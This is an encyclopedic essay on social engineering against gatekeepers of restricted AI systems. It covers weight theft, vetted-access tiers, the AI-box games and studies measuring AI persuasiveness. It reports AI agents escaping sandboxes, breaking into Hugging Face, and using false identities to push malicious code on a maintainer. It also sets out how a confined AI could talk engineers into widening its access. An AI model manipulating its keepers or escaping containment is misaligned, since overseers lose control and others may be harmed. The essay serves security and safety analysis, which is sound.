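# Social engineering and the security of restricted AI systems

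## Restricted access and the people it depends on

Social engineering is the use of deception, pressure or persuasion to get a person to grant access, reveal a secret or take an action. It is much older than computing, and intruders still use it to get into systems whose technical defences they cannot break. It matters in AI safety because developers restrict who can use, copy or connect their most capable systems, and they rely on people to enforce those restrictions. Engineers approve connections, staff vet customers, and suppliers hold keys. Outsiders seeking access, and the AI system itself, may find these people easier to get past than the technical defences.

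### What developers restrict, and why

Restricted access means any arrangement that limits who can use, copy or change an AI system, or what the system itself can reach.

An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), they contain the result of training that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can run the model with only the weights, the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. RAND estimated that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nobody then monitors how the thief uses the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most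 capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell the use of the model, restricting who may send requests and which requests get an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that the products are separate because people could misuse the model's abilities to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Defenders need those abilities too, so Anthropic does not switch them off for everyone. A model that finds a weakness in a hospital's software is as useful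 to someone who wants to repair it as to someone who wants to break in.

The third thing to restrict is what the model itself can reach. Many models now work as agents, using tools and completing many steps without a person directing each one. Developers often run and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems, to contain errors and hostile actions. Sandboxes can fail for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, and the earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%. This didn't require anyone to make a wrong decision, but people do decide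 how strong a sandbox is and whether to open it when a test seems to need a connection.

### What counts as social engineering

Official definitions of social engineering vary in scope. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several definitions, all of which involve trickery. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broader ones add unauthorised access and fraud. SNIA's *social engineering*, a dictionary entry from the storage-industry association, reproduces a definition from an international standard that covers manipulating people into performing actions as well as into divulging secrets.

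The broader wording suits AI systems better. A gatekeeper is a person whose decision can widen access to an AI system or widen what the system can reach. Gatekeepers often have no secret to give away, but they can grant this access just by approving a request. An AI system could use only true statements to persuade an engineer to open a network connection, and the connection would be no safer than if the system had lied. The definition should therefore include pressure and persuasion as well as deception.

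Social engineering does not include exploiting a software flaw, which needs nobody's agreement because the program itself does something its makers did not intend. *Social Engineering (security)*, from the engineering association IEEE, also distinguishes attacks on human trust, fear and deference to authority from attacks on firewalls or operating systems. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* contrasts two incidents of July 2026, one of each kind. In one, OpenAI agents exploited vulnerabilities in their test environment on the way to breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

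An honest mistake is different again, because nobody induces it. An administrator leaves a database open to the internet, or a researcher keeps a spare copy of sensitive files on a laptop. Such errors are common. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends the 2024 work from weights to technical know-how. According to a figure it cites, more than 11% of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the breached organisation. The report lists misconfiguration, software vulnerabilities and social engineering as separate routes of attack.

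A software flaw, a careless setting and a manipulated member of staff can all give an attacker the same access, but they need different remedies. A developer can patch a flaw, and an automatic check can catch many careless settings. A manipulator, however, watches how the target responds and changes the story, so training staff to recognise a known pretext helps only until someone thinks of another.

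The wider definition of social engineering covers bribery and extortion. RAND files them separately, under "human intelligence", because they are methods used by spies, but extortion is plainly a form of pressure, and a bribe is an inducement that usually comes with some persuasion. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read, and the model follows them. This falls outside the definition because the target is a program, even if the method looks much like fooling a person.

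Social engineering is also cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop of twenty security and AI specialists, who rated it feasible even for the weakest class of attacker in RAND's scheme, which means roughly one person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The rating is an expert judgement about stealing know-how and does not measure how often attacks succeed against the servers that hold a model's weights. The researchers' reason for it was that such attacks succeed mainly through human and process failures on the defender's side and require little technical skill.

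### The decisions on which restriction rests

An organisation that restricts access to an AI system relies on a fairly small set of recurring human decisions. Most of these decisions are routine, and the people who make them may not think of themselves as guarding an AI model.

| Decision | Who typically makes it | What a wrong decision opens |
|---|---|---|
| Approving network access | The engineer in charge of a test or a server | The AI system gains a route to outside computers and to the people who use them. |
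| Reviewing code | A fellow engineer or a project's maintainer | Hostile code enters trusted software and runs with all of that software's permissions. |
| Resetting passwords | Help-desk staff, often at a supplier | An impostor takes over a real employee's account and everything it can reach. |
| Hiring | Managers and recruiters | An adversary's candidate becomes an insider, with legitimate access from the first day. |
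| Admitting customers | The developer's verification staff | A malicious user gets the less guarded version of the model under an approved name. |
| Appointing contractors | Purchasing and security staff | Every weakness in the contractor's own security becomes a way into the developer's systems. |
| Responding to alerts | The analyst or researcher on duty | A theft or an escape that the monitoring has already caught carries on. |

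Customer admission is the decision whose effect is easiest to quantify. In October 2026, Anthropic widened its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals into three tiers, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the terms. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant has authority to test, and reviews may take a few weeks. Specialized Access is for organisations that test power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

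Anthropic then measured what each tier unlocks by running another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without membership of the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Only the applicant's approved status changed, so on this test a false application that got through the Red Team review would raise the number of successful attempts from zero to 34.

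The developer does not always make that decision alone. When Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams on 30 November 2026, it invited account owners and administrators to apply on behalf of their teams, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). The developer can verify an agency but knows much less about who uses the model there, so it depends on the agency's administrators, their passwords and their hiring. Vetted access has already failed at least once, when outsiders used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, without authorisation.

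Mistakes in hiring and contracting can last longer than mistakes in the other decisions. A password reset gives an impostor one account until somebody notices, but a planted employee may stay for years and collect permissions. RAND uses the term "candidate placement" for an adversary training its own people to be strong applicants for sensitive posts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as costly but highly effective. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed widely about how feasible many human-intelligence and supply-chain attacks were, but they came close to consensus that insiders in general (employees, contractors and suppliers with legitimate access) are a significant source of risk.

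The last decision in the sequence is how to respond to an alert. The attacker wants delay at this stage, but accounts of social engineering often leave it out because the attacker doesn't seem to be asking for anything. Someone has to decide whether an odd log entry justifies stopping work, and a plausible explanation from the right colleague, or from the system under test, may persuade them to carry on. Delay also happens without manipulation. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that OpenAI's teams had seen agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May 2026, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone talked the staff out of acting, but the warnings did not lead to a sufficient response, which is the same result a manipulator would want.

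Even a sensible gatekeeper can make the wrong decision. Refusing a request can have immediate consequences, such as a stalled experiment or an angry customer, while the harm from wrongly approving one is uncertain and may never come to light. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that AI researchers work in a culture of openness, which makes a stranger's technical question look like ordinary professional interest. They also observe that remote work removes informal checks, such as asking a colleague across the desk whether they really sent a message.

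### Two directions of attack

Both the AI system and people or organisations outside can try to manipulate a gatekeeper. If the system succeeds, it gains something its developers meant to keep from it, such as access to a network or tool, a longer run, or a copy of itself elsewhere. Outsiders, such as criminal groups, rival companies or foreign intelligence services, may seek a copy of the model's weights or the use of an account that can access the model.

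Older writing on AI safety concentrates on the outward direction, which it calls AI boxing. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore define this as the attempt to isolate a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world, apart from limited communication with a human liaison. They identify the liaison as the person the AI is most likely to persuade. Work on information security concentrates on the inward direction. RAND's scale of attackers, for instance, includes only humans, from a lone amateur to a state operation with a thousand specialists. The inward direction is also better documented. RAND found real-world precedents for the vast majority of the 38 ways it thought an attacker might steal weights, but documented cases of AI systems manipulating people to get past a barrier are few and recent.

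A thief and a model trying to escape can target the same employee because both need the permissions that employee holds. For example, an engineer who runs safety tests on an unreleased model can, as part of the job, change the sandbox's network settings, which would let the model out, and log in to the servers that hold the weights, which would let a thief in. The requests may look alike, since each could arrive as a few lines of text with a reasonable explanation, and an engineer who habitually approves such requests will be exposed to both. An engineer who gives way to the model also becomes, for practical purposes, an insider threat, and the security team may be unable to distinguish this engineer from a colleague who took a bribe.

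The two attackers have different advantages. An outsider can offer money, threaten an employee's family or place a candidate in the next round of hiring, and can try another employee after a refusal. A confined AI system has little except its own output. But the outsider must first invent a reason for the engineer to pay attention, while the engineer already reads the AI system's output as part of the job.

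## The argument that a confined AI could persuade its keepers

Writers on AI safety have argued since the early 1990s that a capable enough AI system could persuade its keepers to release it from any confinement that lets it talk to them. Their argument has five premises.

1. A confined AI system is useful only if its output reaches somebody outside.
2. Somebody who reads the output can widen the system's access, or can influence a person who can.
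3. People sometimes do what they had firmly intended not to do, because someone talked them into it.
4. A capable enough AI system would find what persuades the particular people it deals with.
5. A single success may be irreversible.

If all five premises hold, a confinement that relies on its keepers to refuse will eventually fail against a capable enough system that tries to leave. The premises do not show that a system would try. Writers who use the argument usually add that more access helps with almost any goal, so a system with a goal its makers did not intend would have a reason to seek it.

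### From Vinge to Bostrom

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines, by rules or by physical barriers, and safely use their results. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine themselves locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a five-minute conversation would give the prisoner more than nine years to think. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

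Vinge's prisoner is no cleverer than the masters and only has more time to think. The prisoner's advice need not be false, since the masters may follow it because it helps them. But the extra time would give the prisoner little new information about the masters, who would type only a few dozen sentences in the prisoner's nine years.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, emphasised the AI's skill as well as its speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The text, a message to a mailing list, opens with an imagined dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other answers that a mind faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When the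 first speaker objects that a person can always say no, the second proposes a bet.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk that the philosopher David Chalmers developed into a paper the following year, describes his proposal for confining AI. Researchers would create AI inside a simulated world, go slowly and let no information in from outside. They could watch the simulated minds, but those minds must not be able to discern how the watchers react, or they could use the reactions to work out how to persuade people to release them. A serious drawback is that nobody can put a question to a system that receives nothing from outside.

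By 2012 the discussion had turned to oracles, AI systems that answer questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed ways an oracle might get out, including social manipulation, pretended goodwill, blackmail and bribery. Its answers could also change the outside world in ways that eventually lead to its release, without any keeper having to decide to free it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from the same Oxford institute, adds that people might come to depend on an oracle. But it concludes that oracles are "strictly safer" than AI systems that act freely, and that developers can add many further precautions.

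In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) took up Chalmers's problem as a computer scientist. The paper formally defines the "confinement problem", reviews existing solutions and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment. Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefit from the system. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. Bostrom treated confinement as one of several control methods, distinguished physical barriers from limits on outgoing information, and regarded human gatekeepers as a weak point against a superintelligent persuader.

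Vinge used the argument to dismiss confinement altogether. The 2012 papers accept most of the same premises but recommend confinement to gain time or as one safeguard among others. Their position is easier to defend, because confinement can be useful even if it will eventually fail.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky's bet became a game in which two people talk over text chat, one playing a confined AI and the other its gatekeeper. His page of rules sets a minimum of two hours and describes the first two games, in which he played the AI. Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in the first game, in March 2002, would have received $10 for keeping the AI confined. David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in the second, would have received $20. Both had doubted that any words could persuade them, but both let the AI out.

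The fullest recent account of the AI box game is *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), by a gatekeeper who writes as Datawitch. In Datawitch's summary of the rules, the person playing the AI may lie and may threaten the gatekeeper within the fiction, but may not offer or threaten anything real. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full time, but may be irrational, step out of the role or refuse without giving a reason. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, and cannot lose before the time is up. Yudkowsky did not intend the contest to be fair. According to the rules, the players are "attempting to resolve a disputed question", and a game that one side has no chance of winning would also resolve it.

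The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI, which makes the game much narrower than the danger it represents. *AI-box experiment*, a sceptical wiki article, quotes a rule that a gatekeeper has not yet lost by accepting a complex blueprint from the AI or allowing it a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit. In one later game, the AI player recorded a defeat because the gatekeeper never released the AI, although the gatekeeper had given it the medical databases of 500 hospitals and continuous video from people's phones, and had agreed to release nanobots it had designed.

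Players normally publish only the result. Yudkowsky explained on the mailing list in July 2002 that readers of a transcript would say "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and conclude that they were safe. Datawitch also kept the rule because the conversation contained private things and because, in Datawitch's view, it would have gone differently if the players had expected an audience.

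Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered stakes of up to $5,000. According to *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the effect that losing had. Russell Wallace, one of the gatekeepers who held out, seriously considered the question of release but wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

Justin Corwin played the longest series, with 26 games as the AI. Bloom and Multicore report that Corwin won many but not all of them. They also report that Corwin approached the gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had volunteered, and that Corwin's games, unlike Yudkowsky's, had no time limit.

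A player who writes as Tuxedage lost a game as the AI in January 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper, against Fjoelsvider, and once as the AI, against SoundLogic. Later that year Tuxedage lost twice more as the AI. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The stakes were $300 for playing, or $750 in total if the AI got out. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* records another defeat for the AI player, who had started bluffing while still recruiting an opponent.

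| Who played the AI | Games | AI let out | AI kept in | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | 0 | The gatekeeper received $10 or $20 for holding out. |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | 2 | Gatekeepers offered stakes of up to $5,000. |
| Corwin | 26 | Many | At least one | There was no time limit, and Corwin chose whom to approach. |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | 1 | 3 | At least one game carried a fee and a prize. |
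| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tuxedage was the gatekeeper. |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No money was at stake, and the players shared a home. |
| Player who bluffed | 1 | 0 | 1 | The AI player recruited the gatekeeper publicly. |
| Player granted the hospital databases | 1 | 0 | 1 | The gatekeeper stayed anonymous. |

Excluding Corwin's series, the AI got out in 5 of 13 games. The list is incomplete. A page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists one more game, between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka, which unusually has a public log. At least two people who commented on Datawitch's account had won as gatekeepers and never written it up. One suspected that this was common, because a gatekeeper who wins as expected has nothing to report.

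### What the games are evidence for

People kept saying that they could not imagine anything an AI might say that would persuade them against their will. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that the games were meant to show that they were wrong. A few games are enough for that purpose, because if someone says that no words could persuade them and a person of ordinary abilities then does so in an evening, the claim was mistaken, at least for that person and in that setting. Datawitch, for example, thought defeat impossible and agreed to play only to settle the point. After about four hours, Datawitch was exhausted and typed the words that released the AI.

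SoundLogic lost by agreeing to release Tuxedage. When asked in the comments whether that decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said, after a fair bit of thought, that it did not. SoundLogic did not consider it a momentary slip, because the willingness had lasted quite a while. A keeper's later regret does not prevent an escape, since the keeper has to agree only for as long as it takes to act.

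Nobody can derive a success rate from these results, because players chose one another, rules and stakes varied, and people reported only some games. Even enthusiasts disagree about the overall record. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay about who should guard an AI, puts the AI's success rate at about half. Tuxedage believed in 2013 that only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI, and called such victories the exception. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

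The games are also weak evidence about how people would guard a real system. A gatekeeper in the game knows that the other player is human and that nothing will happen after the release. Some gatekeepers may have given in because they wanted others to take the danger of AI more seriously, as commenters on Datawitch's account suspected. Playing for money should weaken such motives, and Yudkowsky's two defeats came in the games with larger stakes. But three games are too few to tell whether the money or the change of opponent made the difference. In other ways, the game is harder for the AI player than a real attempt would be for an AI. The player has human abilities and a few hours, while a real keeper might read the system's output for months.

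Because the players withhold transcripts, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations applies to a given game. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread opened by Byzantine Laser, one participant asked why anybody should believe that the games took place. Another replied that they knew some of the people involved and found them sincere, but agreed that someone ought to run the experiment properly and publish it. Somebody did read the log of Tuxedage's victory and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. One commenter on Datawitch's game proposed that a trusted third party routinely read each log and report only a few facts, such as whether the gatekeeper had taken a bribe or had wanted to make a point about AI safety. This would protect the players' privacy and remove the worst doubts. Yudkowsky is right that readers would dismiss a single published transcript, but that is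 a poor reason to withhold the information that would show whether the result applies outside the game.

### Objections to the premises, and the replies

The premise that a useful AI must communicate is almost self-evident. A developer could store the system on a disk and never run it, as a participant in the same thread pointed out, but then there would be no reason to have built it. A more serious objection is that AI companies no longer keep their models in boxes. Several people who discussed Datawitch's game observed that companies connect their models to the internet and sell them. One commenter replied that companies screen a model before releasing it, partly by having people read what it writes and judge whether it is fit for contact with the world. On this view, the keeper now decides whether to approve a model for release. The reply is correct but incomplete, because companies also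 still confine models for particular tests, in which engineers can change the settings.

An organisation could let one group talk to a confined AI and allow only people who never talk to it to change its access. One participant in the forum thread compared this to prison therapists, who talk to prisoners for hours but cannot unlock a cell. Another replied that an AI does not need a formal release. Someone who reads its output might run a program on a connected computer, follow harmless-looking advice or build something to the system's design, and an ordinary researcher could do any of these. The reader might also argue the system's case to someone who controls its access. The separation still makes the system's task harder, because it must also persuade this second person, who hears its argument only secondhand and can ask why the first is so keen. Some designs build on the same idea by restricting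 communication with the system further.

An obvious objection to the premise that people yield to persuasion is that a keeper can decide in advance to refuse everything. Tuxedage, who had played both sides, advised gatekeepers to do this and thought that by default they should win. One reader of Tuxedage's post, who warned that their memory was extremely fallible, recalled a series of games in which everyone released the AI except one woman, who considered AI research immoral and refused to discuss the matter beyond a certain point. Another reader connected this recollection to an old mailing-list post, apparently by Corwin.

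That kind of refusal works in a game because the gatekeeper has nothing else to do, but a real keeper has to make decisions. Yudkowsky set out to refute a proposal to hold the AI "until it convinces us that it's Friendly". Under that proposal, the keeper has to judge whether the evidence is convincing and so cannot resolve to ignore it. Similarly, an engineer who handles requests for tools, files and network connections cannot refuse them all, because most are legitimate. An engineer who did so would soon lose the job, or the developer would stop using the system.

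Keepers can still adopt a blanket refusal for a short list of actions that never have a good reason, such as connecting a particular test machine to the internet. Better still, an organisation can arrange the equipment so that no single person can take these actions, rather than rely on anyone's resolve. The objection therefore holds only for a few drastic requests, not for the many ordinary ones.

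A commenter on Datawitch's game argued that no single containment failure need be irreversible, and compared AI containment with fire safety. Builders assume that fires will start, so they put electrical junctions in metal boxes, divide buildings into compartments and leave gaps between buildings. The commenter said we should likewise assume that careless people will let AI systems out all the time, and check whether large computers elsewhere are running the programs their owners ordered.

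Such checks would help to find an escaped copy, but they would not undo what it had already done. They also depend on the cooperation of everyone who owns enough computing power, including those who would like to keep the copy. RAND's point that a developer cannot recall stolen weights also applies to weights that a model has sent out itself. Most of what a keeper can grant, however, is easy to take back. If an engineer gives a system an extra tool on Monday, a colleague can remove it on Tuesday, provided that somebody notices and nothing lasting has happened. The premise is true of only a few kinds of decision, chiefly those that let weights leave or let the system act on outside computers.

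### Prison guards and parole boards

People who doubt the argument often point to prisons. Prisoners have every reason to talk their way out, some are more intelligent than their guards, and they have years to try, yet guards rarely let them go. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* applies the point to Yudkowsky. If he can persuade a gatekeeper half the time, he should also be able to persuade a prison guard within a few hours, which the essay calls highly doubtful. It concludes that the games used the wrong gatekeepers, because people who enjoy strange arguments about AI and pride themselves on changing their minds make poor guards. It suggests choosing people with a simple and settled morality instead, or training people not to yield to new arguments.

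A commenter on that essay replied that prisoners have little to offer or threaten. A guard who frees a prisoner will almost certainly be punished, and the prisoner must then hide for life. An AI could perhaps offer its keeper much more. Another commenter answered that a person who released a dangerous AI would also face disgrace and perhaps arrest, and that the game leaves this out because the AI player can invent a story in which the gatekeeper goes unpunished. Both have a point, since the outcome would depend on whether the keeper believed the AI's promises and expected anyone to find out.

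A simpler explanation for the low number of releases is that guards cannot release anyone. In the forum thread that Byzantine Laser began, a participant observed that a prisoner faces an organisation, which punishes disloyal staff and checks their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a cell-block guard who wanted to help would still have to get the prisoner past another guard at the front door, who has no interest in that prisoner. If so, prisons show that a well-arranged institution can hold people despite having fallible staff, but they do not show that the staff resist persuasion.

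The people who draw the comparison cite the rarity of escapes, but none of them gives a figure for how often prisoners manipulate staff. Escape statistics do not measure this. They include escapes that involve no persuasion, such as when hospital patients slip away from their escorts. One commenter on Datawitch's game knew of two such escapes at a single hospital system. The statistics also omit cases in which staff carry a message, bring in a telephone or skip a search, unless an escape follows.

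One well-known escape shows how little help a prisoner may need from each person. In June 2015 two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in New York State. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop and had become close to both men, had smuggled in hacksaw blades and other tools. An officer, Gene Palmer, delivered frozen meat to them as a favour, with some of the blades hidden inside. Palmer said he had not known what was in it. Neither Mitchell nor Palmer had the power to release a prisoner. A single case cannot establish how common such favours are, but a count of guards who unlocked a gate would not have included this escape.

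One participant in the forum thread compared the AI's keeper to a parole board, which has to decide whether someone is safe to release and which an unreformed prisoner can sometimes convince. This is the closer parallel, because staff who evaluate an AI system must decide whether to trust it with more access, and they do so partly from what it writes. A second participant objected that some prisoners serve life without parole, and that a society could treat dangerous AI in the same way. But then nobody could use the system. Developers build AI systems to deploy them, so nearly every system they confine is a candidate for release.

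### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The most disputed premise is that a capable enough AI would find what persuades its keepers. The disagreement is over whether persuasiveness keeps increasing with intelligence or levels off not far above the level of the best human speakers.

One reason to expect a limit on an AI's power to persuade is that the result also depends on the listener. Even the cleverest player cannot win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and a keeper who ignores every message is in a similar position to that opponent. *AI-box experiment* notes that an adult's far greater intelligence is of little use against a two-year-old who wants a cookie, and that a wider gap in understanding can make persuasion harder. The article also observes that people cling to dogmas despite evidence, argument and social pressure.

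The records of the best players also suggest that no method works on everyone. If Yudkowsky had had one, it would have been worth far more than $20, and it could have funded his institute, which depended on donations. Yet he lost two of his last three games. Tuxedage, after winning, doubted that there is an easy, universal trigger for controlling people, and suspected that each person has a different one that is hard to find. After reading Datawitch's account, one commenter offered to play gatekeeper at ten to one, with a minimum of $10,000 against $1,000, and another offered similar odds. Both were confident only about human opponents, and the first said that a superintelligence might succeed.

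However, failure to imagine a persuasive message is weak evidence that none exists. Datawitch could not imagine losing either, but concluded after the game that "the persuasion power ladder goes much higher than I previously thought". Datawitch also listed advantages that a real AI would have over the human player, including speed, breadth of knowledge and the chance to work on a keeper through eight-hour shifts. A participant in the forum thread compared people planning against a superintelligence to chimpanzees designing a trap for humans, because the chimpanzees can block only the escapes they can think of. The example of the two-year-old doesn't settle much either. Adults may fail to win the argument about the cookie, but they routinely get small children to go where they want by distracting them, using routines and choosing what to offer them.

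Neither side has evidence about minds much more capable than human ones, so how persuasive such a mind could be remains unknown. Measurements of current AI systems can show how they compare with human persuaders, but they don't answer that question.

The practical danger depends less on how persuasive an AI could ultimately become than either side tends to assume. Yudkowsky chose a hard case, in which the keeper knows what the other party wants, has promised to refuse it, and must knowingly give in. Few real decisions are like that. An engineer who approves a network connection for a test needs only a plausible reason to believe that the test requires it, and confidence tricksters of ordinary intelligence supply such reasons every day. *AI-box experiment* scorns the games but reaches a similar view, naming security lapses and outright deception through social engineering as "the bigger concern".

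The argument therefore holds even with a much weaker version of the disputed premise. The system only has to find one person who can widen its access and who will accept a reasonable-sounding request on a busy day, and it may be able to ask more than once. It does not have to be able to persuade every person of every claim. This could work even if the system's persuasive ability were limited to just above that of a competent fraudster. It could also work on keepers who never yield to an argument for releasing an AI, because the request they approve need not mention release.

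## How persuasive AI systems are when measured

Researchers have compared AI systems with human persuaders in large controlled experiments. They have repeatedly measured whether an AI can change someone's opinion or get them to take a small action, such as signing a petition or clicking a link. An attack on a careful gatekeeper can require getting a trained employee to break a rule to their own detriment. Nobody appears to have measured this kind of rule-breaking in a controlled experiment, although a study of fraudulent phone calls came fairly close.

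### Changing an opinion in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, ratings moved 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted ratings by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among participants who initially disagreed.

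That study had no human persuaders for comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite work such as a 2025 study of GPT-4 by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues as a sign that AI might be nearly as persuasive as ordinary people recruited online, or more so. They therefore looked for stronger human persuaders and paid them to win, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. In their experiments on opinions, participants discussed UK policies by text and did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

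| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 paid hours of research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
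| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice, and typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each debater and online worker was. The most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

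When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fading matters more for an election campaign than for a single approval. A more serious limit is that the participants had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds.

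### From percentage points to people

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people would sign a real petition after talking to an AI for about seven minutes. Its two experiments included 14,779 UK adults, who could sign on a separate website with their name and email address. In the second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral one. Because signing is a yes-or-no outcome, this means about 20 more signers per 100 people.

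Suppose 30 of every 100 people would sign after a neutral conversation and about 50 would sign after a persuasive one. Persuasion would then add about 20 signatures per 100 conversations. An effect of 19.7 percentage points means roughly five persuasive conversations for each extra signature. The first experiment found an effect of 12.8 points, or about eight conversations for each extra signature.

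An average shift on an opinion scale does not measure how many people changed sides. A shift of 9.4 points could mean that everybody moved about nine points, or that ten people in a hundred moved 94 points and the others stayed where they were. The comparison with human experts does include this number. Of every hundred people who began by opposing the policy, 48 supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader.

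Average donations can also be a misleading measure of how many people an AI persuades. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity. But the AI persuaded only six more people in a hundred to give anything than the canvassers did, and the rest of its lead came from larger gifts.

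### Why opinions are a poor guide to actions

A system that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at getting people to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it, either across 15 combinations of model and conversation type or across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for collecting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model mix all the others.

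Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. An engineer who wants a test to succeed is already inclined to grant a request that would help it, so the petition results may be a better guide to the engineer's decision than the opinion results. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so those results may not apply to riskier requests.

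Other studies show how much the setting matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2,012 people each chose one of five books. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The actual share ranged from 22%, which is consistent with chance, to 61%, depending on how the researchers set up the encounter.

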